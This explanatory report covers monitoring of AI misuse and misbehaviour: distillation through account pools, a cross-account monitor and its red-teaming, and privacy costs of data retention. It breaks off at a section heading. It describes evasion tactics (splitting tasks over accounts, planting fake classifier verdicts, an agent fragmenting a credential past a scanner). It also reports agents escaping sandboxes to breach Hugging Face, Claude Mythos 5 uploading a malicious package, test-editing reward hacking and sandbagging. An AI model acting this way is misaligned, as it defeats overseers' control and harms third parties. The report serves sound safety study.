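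Accounts with the same owner may serve different purposes. The Chinese companies generally bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that traces a pool of accounts to one reseller still has to work out which customer sent each request.

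Accounts involved in the same misuse may send prompts with no similar wording. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 55 per account. It passed off Claude's answers as its own model's and saved at least some of them for training. The requests covered whatever subjects Moonshot's customers asked about, so a monitor that looked for repeated prompts would have found little, and the evidence had to come mainly from how the requests arrived.

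Banning accounts may only move the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization first, so that it can act against the whole operation. It can also require users to verify their identity. OpenAI bans entire networks, which can amount to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Under such a policy, a single mistaken link to a network can get an innocent user banned.

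Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. None of the three companies it accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made similar accusations against six companies, including those three, in a September 2026 advisory on distillation.

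Showing that accounts work together is easier than showing who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign without offering hard evidence.

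### Comparing requests across all users

In their May 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues describe a monitor that does not need to know who owns an account. They reasoned that the parts of an attack retain subtle similarities because they serve the same goal, even when the attacker disguises each part. The monitor looks for these similarities in four steps, which involve comparing innocent users' text with that of strangers:

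1. A standard monitor gives each request, read together with its session so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing group of requests. It adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group stores its most suspicious texts.
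4. If the request has a high score, or if the group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious texts from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside those texts and decides whether to allow it.

Grouping makes the comparison fast enough for live use. If a provider has a million stored sessions in 1,000 groups, each new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. The full system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because few requests reach the language model in the last step.

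To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model supervises others. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It divided a hacking exercise from Cybench, a public collection, into jobs that resembled ordinary software engineering, and gave each job to a fresh session of GPT-5.2. The monitor received only the GPT-5.2 sessions, which are all a provider would see if an attacker ran the supervisor privately.

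On ten hard exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and about 37% with GPT-5.2's help when it disguised the jobs. It solved 40% when it did not disguise them, so hiding the purpose lowered its success rate only slightly.

A standard monitor caught nearly all the attacks that split a task within one session, but only about 20% of those that split it over many accounts. On average, it caught the single-session attacks while they were still gaining access to the target, but the multi-account attacks could carry out essentially the whole intrusion before it detected them.

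The researchers then hid 50 attacks among recorded sessions from coding and web agents, and repeated the test five times with different innocent sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
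|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85% | 4.30% |

With 100 innocent conversations per harmful one and a false positive rate of 1.47%, the cross-account monitor caught about 33 of 50 attacks, and the standard monitor caught 27 or 28. To catch 85% of attacks, the cross-account monitor needed less than half the false positive rate that the standard monitor did. At that setting, the cross-account monitor's slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68% of attacks.

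### False alarms and simulated traffic

Even the lowest false positive rate in the table is about 15 times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed in its comparisons. At that lowest rate, if 1 conversation in 10,000 belonged to an attack, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, even with perfect recall. That precision might be good enough to choose conversations for closer review, but Brown and colleagues' monitor refuses requests.

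The researchers report that the cross-account monitor's advantage persists but narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because its recall figures come from different false positive rates, but it does show that detection gets harder. With ten innocent conversations per harmful one, the monitor caught 87% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%. With 100, it caught 85% at a rate of 4.3%. More traffic probably puts more innocent text into each group, so the parts of an attack stand out less. A live service could easily have thousands of innocent conversations for each harmful one.

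The traffic was also simulated. The researchers used hacking exercises as a stand-in for real attacks and had the monitor treat them all as forbidden, although people legitimately use such exercises to learn. Ordinary software engineering and defensive security work were allowed. A provider with many security professionals among its customers would have a harder time detecting misuse, because their work resembles an intrusion much more than routine programming does.

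### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They had more information than a real attacker would, because a dashboard showed them the monitor's scores and the group it had assigned each request to.

The researchers found that changes in names and vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack over several neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous texts also stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consult several related groups for each request, discard duplicates and pass only the most suspicious texts to the language model.

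Some red-teamers planted fake approvals and fake classifier verdicts addressed to the monitor. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within one conversation.

The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People developing a jailbreak try many variations, and the red-teamers kept reusing theirs after switching identities, so the monitor could compare several versions of the same jailbreak. It flagged harmful requests more often as related text accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then levelled off.

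This advantage depends on attackers repeating themselves, and someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak may need only one attempt. Six people produced all the attacks, so repetition may also have been more common than it would be among unrelated attackers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts of a task can still complete some of it.

### What no single provider receives

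An attacker can also split a task among several AI companies. Even a company that compares all of its own accounts may then lack most of the evidence.

Some real operations already use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says such cases are increasingly common and describes a probable Russian influence operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

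Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. Claude wrote their messages, a model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made the pictures. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

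When one company's model would refuse a request, a platform can also send it to another company's model. Researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, many of them virologists, reached it through an outside platform. The platform's developers set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic could block a request, and the competitor could read its own model's answer, but neither company would see both the refusal and the answer. The platform also used a service that retained no text, so there was no history to review later.

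Companies can recover some of this evidence by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its director's testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information such as likely attackers, attack methods and technical indicators, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the forum to detect distillation.

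Competition law makes the companies cautious about cooperating. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, US authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. The US agencies' advisory nevertheless urges AI companies to work with cloud platforms, and with the aggregators that resell access to many models, to compare activity. Some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so a provider may have nothing to compare.

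Shared indicators are most useful when attackers reuse network addresses, payment cards or proxy services. They help much less with a task split into harmless-looking parts, because a company that finds nothing suspicious in its part has no reason to report it. To find such a task, companies would need to apply something like Brown and colleagues' grouping method to their combined traffic.

Sharing information between companies can't reveal what happens on a model that an attacker runs privately. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the private supervisor model had the whole plan and put the answers together. It couldn't solve any of the ten hard exercises without GPT-5.2, though, and its requests gave the provider something to monitor. When the researchers used a stronger supervisor, Zhipu's GLM-5, it solved 90% of the exercises with or without disguised help from GPT-5.2. An attacker who could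 privately run a model that capable would have had little reason to send the provider anything.

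## Monitoring the AI's own misbehaviour

Users can hide harmful intent by splitting a task or changing accounts. But an agent can misbehave even when its user has no such intent, so a monitor that reads only prompts can at most identify risky situations.

The wording of a task can greatly affect that risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking exercises that were hard to solve and seemed to have internet access by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. A prompt monitor could have marked the exercises that did not mention the internet as about 30 times riskier. It could not have separated the 60 bad runs from the other 439, because the difference between them arose after the prompt.

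### The four parts of an agent's record

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a shop's discount function pass its tests. One test expects a £100 coat with 10% off to cost £90, but the function returns £110. The agent changes the test to expect £110 instead of fixing the function, then reports that all the tests pass. This is reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the job.

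A monitor could read the agent's final answer, its actions (tool calls and their results), its written reasoning, or the full transcript, which includes all of these and the instructions.

| Part of the record | What it contains in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A true statement that all the tests pass | Whether the agent changed the function or the test |
| Actions | An edit to the test and none to the function | Whether the agent thought the test was wrong |
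| Reasoning | A remark that changing the test is quicker | Whether the agent went on to change it |
| Whole record | The request, the remark, the edit and the report | Any motive the agent did not write down |

Honest agents also edit tests, for example when a shop has changed its prices and an old test is out of date. An agent might give this as its reason even though it has just opened a pricing document showing that the test's price of £90 is still correct. The document is in the tool results and the excuse is in the reasoning, so a monitor needs to see both to find the contradiction.

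### Reasoning monitors and action monitors

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published tests of how much a monitor can detect from different parts of a record. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input or surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor finds evidence that the change influenced the model.
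- Process tests check whether the monitor can find a valid route to the answer when the model answers correctly.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect something about the model's behaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of their tests. It scores the outcome tests by multiplying recall by the share of innocent cases the monitor doesn't flag, then taking the square root. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, but the score still penalises false alarms much less than a provider would have to. A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate scores 0.85, while one with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate scores 0.77, even though a provider with millions of agent runs could use only the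 second.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for Astra, and gave all three monitors the model's inputs. It concluded that highly destructive actions would usually be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake, and the reasoning may then reveal the motive.

A monitor may also need to read the actions as a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The agent then split the credential into disguised fragments and rejoined them later, so the scanner never received it whole. Each step could look acceptable by itself, although the agent stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the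 scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

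### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agents read, wrote and did. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups. Human reviewers received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no real cases of sabotage or deliberate underperformance. It also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently. But employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence of how much well-hidden misbehaviour the monitor catches.

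This monitoring concentrated on coding, but the worst known incident happened in research tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents taking cybersecurity tests in July escaped their isolated environment through Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might have solutions to their tests.

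OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, a cybersecurity tool detected agents scanning the network, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. After an outage on July 4, responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious internal activity until July 19.

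cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a European think tank, argues that concealment was not the main problem. Parts of the agents' reasoning seem to have recognized that their actions were illegitimate. But a signal that appears across millions of runs produces too many alerts to be useful, and the first warnings that staff could act on came from monitoring of the infrastructure.

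OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made with hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff may not act on a warning. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. It expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has also extended misbehaviour monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

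Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

The drop in flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitors with the full context generally do worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour like the stolen token from the actions alone, so the drop probably reflects some real improvement.

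### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

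In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

Anthropic had to compare the tool results with Mythos 5's reasoning to show that the model had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. The tool results contained the evidence, and the reasoning contained the model's interpretation of it. There was no final answer to read because the session timed out while the model was still working.

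The researchers showed each tool result to a separate copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. These copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in 27%. At one point the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

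An unreleased research model showed a weaker form of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, and in its reasoning, it classified 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the same evidence that way.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real website with real users, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. To catch this mistake, a monitor has to notice that the agent hasn't considered ownership or permission.

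Even the full record did not settle what Mythos 5 believed. In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote.

The researchers therefore reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model's stated doubts had little effect on its actions until the evidence was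 unambiguous.

### When reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, uses Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run and does not receive the agent's explanations.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
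|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Research model | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm | 7% |

The offline monitor treated Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated as true. In the research model's case, only the reasoning revealed the incident, since the actions looked like an ordinary exercise. A provider could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version flagged the run. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce the false alarms of both versions. Anthropic's comparison used only the incident transcripts, so it does not show how many ordinary runs the monitor would flag without the reasoning.

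The classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from misusing Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. The prompts, which described an offensive hacking exercise, probably triggered them. When Anthropic ran the classifiers on only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. They detected hacking, which was part of the exercise, rather than the move from a test machine to a real company. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

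### What a full record may lack

Models do not write down everything that influences them. cep cites research in which the rates at which models disclosed reward hacking in their reasoning were mostly below 20%. The agent in the discount example might write only "update the test" and give no reason.

If a task is hard enough, the model may have to work through it in writing. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can still fail when a model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. Both findings can be true, because a model could write out every step of a calculation but omit the hint that led it to choose its method. Astra can also do many more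 tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and on those tasks a monitor can read only the actions.

Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol on this kind of control. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote disproportionately less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across 12 models, whether more control made a model harder to monitor depended on the type of control and the test.

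Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a model's reward depends on what its reasoning contains, the model can learn to leave out incriminating remarks without behaving any better. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's analysis of a case in which reasoning was accidentally graded during training. The review argues that an effect too small to detect in OpenAI's data could still do substantial damage over a large training run without changing the model's monitorability score. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning.

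Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, may leave no evidence. Suppose a model that can solve 80 of 100 problems deliberately gives wrong answers to 30 of those 80 and writes plausible reasoning for each mistake. A weaker model that tries its best and solves 50 could produce the same record, so a monitor could not tell the two apart. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model evaded monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag without being detected, but not that it would do so without instructions.

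The log of one run may also omit the effects of an agent's actions. Before the Hugging Face breach, agents left messages for one another in the names of folders in Artifactory. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated this way. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found online, making them available to agents in later tests. A monitor reading only that agent's log could find the post but not what other agents did with the credentials. To follow the whole attack, it would have to combine the logs of many agents, much as a misuse monitor combines activity from several accounts.

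Sometimes the missing evidence comes from the user. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search users' reactions for signs that a model has done something wrong. In the discount example, the developer might return the next day to ask why customers are paying too much. This method can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after a user has reacted to them.

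### Evidence from activations

A model's activations might contain information that its reasoning leaves out. Anthropic used two tools to look for such information in the Mythos 5 incident. The first measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the tool linked activations to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample, although the model had written no such words. A signal only 1.4 times as common as in the comparison sample would be weak evidence for a monitor.

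The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph of text. At 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning did not. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

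Anthropic also asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not, but then carried on with its task. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of these (about 5%), so a monitor that relied on this sign would have missed the rest. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if that comparison used only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model did not carry on, a 5% rate would produce fewer than one sign on average. The autoencoder may also have been describing the argument that the model was writing, rather than a hidden motive.

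A probe trained for this purpose might do better, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the reasoning. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers cannot reliably label a model's hidden doubts by reading its text. They could instead instruct a model to sandbag, which would make the labels certain, but the probe might then learn to recognize the instruction rather than the sandbagging.

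## What each kind of monitoring costs in privacy

A provider needs a record of what a person typed weeks ago to catch a harmful task that they split over several weeks. It can't tell in advance who will attack, so it has to keep the same record for everyone. How much privacy users lose depends on what the provider stores, for how long, whether it can link the text to a person, and who reads it.

### What each view has to keep

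| View | What the provider has to hold | For how long | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The prompt | Until the monitor has scored it | Nobody |
| Completion | The reply so far | Until the reply ends | Nobody |
| Exchange | The prompt and the reply so far | Until the reply ends | Nobody |
| Whole conversation or agent run | Every message and tool call | Until the session ends, which may take an agent days | A session |
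| Account history | Text, summaries or scores from past sessions | Weeks or months | An account |
| Many accounts | Text, summaries or scores from all users | Days to months | Nobody, if the monitor only compares requests; otherwise cards, devices and network addresses |

An exchange monitor can score the request for the office-network program and the program as the model writes it, then discard both, leaving nothing for a hacker to steal or a court to demand. In an ordinary chat, a conversation monitor may not need to keep much more, because the app usually resends the earlier messages with each new one.

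Account history is the first view that requires both storage and an identity. It works best if each person has only one account, which gives the provider a reason to ask for a payment card or an ID document as well.

A monitor that groups similar requests from all users can work with less identifying information than an account monitor. However, it exposes more people's words, because a language model processes texts from unrelated users together.

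These are minimums for the monitor itself, and a flag can expose much more. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff who assess a flagged conversation may look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. A monitor that reads single exchanges can thus lead to a person reading months of an account's history, if that history still exists.

### Current retention rules

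By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of developers' API use for 30 days. These logs may include prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm.

When a business user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. The flag alone triggers these longer periods, so they also apply to chats flagged by mistake.

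In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default, but Google could keep conversations chosen for human review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting them protects the user if the text leaks, but prevents Google from using the text to judge an account's history. For developers using the Gemini API, Google kept prompts and replies for 55 days to look for abuse.

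### Zero-retention contracts

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let an outside company store their clients' information. AI providers offer approved businesses a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request.

OpenAI makes some exceptions to zero retention. It scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps suspected images for manual review whatever the contract. It also doesn't offer zero retention for some features, including fine-tuning, so a customer who fine-tuned a model to use a private cipher would leave a trace of the training in logs that OpenAI keeps for 30 days.

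Under a zero-retention contract, a provider can still run probes and monitors that read the prompt, the completion or both. A monitor can also read any earlier messages that arrive with a request. The provider can't run monitors that need the text of earlier sessions, whether from one account or many, and it can't review traffic later or rescan it with a better monitor. Anthropic was able to look for more cases of Claude breaking into real systems only because it had kept the transcripts.

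The provider may still learn that a classifier raised a flag, and could count flags per account. But the arithmetic for split tasks showed that a count is of little use against someone who needs only six harmless-looking answers.

### The most capable models in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the affected models, which have included Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since November 9. Anthropic keeps these models' prompts and completions for at least 30 days, even when a customer uses the models through another company's cloud. The terms for other Claude models did not change.

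Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of misuse that a provider can find only by comparing requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. The other is a large campaign, such as espionage or data extortion. The change in retention affected only organizations with zero-retention arrangements, because Anthropic already kept consumers' chats.

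By default, no Anthropic employee can read the text retained under this policy. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These controls make secret browsing harder, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic's choice of reviewers and its security.

In August, OpenAI announced that businesses could go on using its frontier models with zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. The difference is smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI's API rules let it withdraw zero retention for a particular model from a particular customer, with written notice. It can then store the customer's text in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. If it needs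 to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the text its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Anthropic retains data by default but has made exceptions. Until a new system is ready, eligible businesses can use the three Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, but the company cannot look for patterns across sessions it has not kept. It can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. OpenAI's default is zero retention, which it reserves the right to end.

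### Innocent people under review

At a provider with 10 million accounts, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts each month would expose about 100,000 innocent people to review. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the monitor catches 90% of those, only 900 of the nearly 101,000 flagged accounts would belong to attackers, or fewer than 1 in 100. Reviewing every flagged account for five minutes would take about 8,400 hours, roughly a month's work for 50 people.

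A second automated stage can keep human reviewers from seeing most of the innocent users' accounts. If it clears 95% of the false flags and upholds 90% of the correct ones, reviewers see about 5,000 innocent accounts and 810 attackers. It also clears 90 attackers whom reviewers would otherwise have seen.

Long retention adds to the privacy burden. If the provider kept everything its monitor flagged for two years, and errors fell at random, about 21% of innocent accounts, or 2.1 million people, would eventually have flagged text in storage at any one time. Real errors cluster among certain users, so the number would be smaller, but the same toxicologists, security engineers and crime novelists would be reviewed repeatedly.

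Evidence that clears a user can be as private as evidence of misuse. For example, the toxicologist's past questions about treating overdoses may contain details about patients.

### Keeping less than the full text

A provider can keep something smaller than the text, but it then has to ask which attacks the smaller record would miss.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, produces statistics about groups of conversations. Claude first summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, removes groups that come from too few users, and has Claude write a title and description for each remaining group. Without reading anyone's messages, an analyst can learn that many people ask about network inventories. Clio once revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search rankings, although no single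 conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

The minimum group size protects the privacy of rare users, but it can also hide attackers, who are often rare. With a minimum of 100 accounts, analysts would never learn of 30 accounts each asking for a different piece of the same intrusion program. A group description also cannot support a ban, so to act against the spammers, someone has to identify the accounts in the group.

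The hierarchical summaries that Sumers and colleagues developed for computer use stay linked to accounts, so they weaken detection less but also protect privacy less. A reviewer can read a few lines instead of a whole session. However, a summary may omit the web address or file name that connects two sessions, and in several of Azarafrooz's reworded attacks, such small details were the only connection.

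A provider could save even more space by storing only scores, such as one number per session or the capability bits that Magnet uses, and deleting the text. A thief who stole the scores would not learn what anyone wrote, but might learn that a monitor had marked a named person as possibly asking about pathogens. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the score was right, a user who appeals can't cite the text as evidence, and the provider can't rescore the session with a better monitor. Anthropic keeps scores for up to seven years and flagged text for up to two, so some scores may outlast the text they were based on by five years.

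Short buffers protect users' privacy by deleting everything on a schedule, but a patient attacker can spread a task over a longer period than the buffer covers. If someone asks for one part of a six-part task every 12 days, a 30-day log never holds more than three parts. Keeping flagged text for longer helps little, because the parts of a well-split task rarely trigger a flag and so are deleted first. A 30-day log would cover all of a faster campaign, such as DeepSeek's two weeks of copying Claude.

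### Processing that the provider cannot read

Both companies concluded that checking each request separately was no longer enough, and they are now building systems that compare stored conversations without letting their employees read them.

In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

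Anthropic's version stores the text in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

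Giving the flags to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen an employee's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It makes less sense if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they would receive the warning about themselves. Providers can reduce this risk by vetting businesses before accepting them, but a respectable company can still have dishonest managers.

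OpenAI can act on its signal without the customer's help, but it can't check the verdict from the signal alone. A customer can appeal a false alert by choosing to show OpenAI the relevant text, so a hospital contesting an alert might have to disclose the material it adopted the system to protect.

Comparing records across customers is also harder. Two customers might each receive a harmless-looking half of the same attack. Linking the halves would require a system that could read both customers' records, because a category and a severity level are too coarse to show the connection. Neither company's announcement explains how its system would compare text held by separate customers.

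Such a system can use confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the people who run the machine. The machine can also use remote attestation to prove to an outsider which program it is running. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these methods can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy because others can audit them. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update could make a sealed program that reports only two fields start reporting ten, so someone outside the company has to examine each version.

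These protections are for businesses. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out. Consumers, who have the least power to negotiate terms, therefore get the weakest technical protection.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

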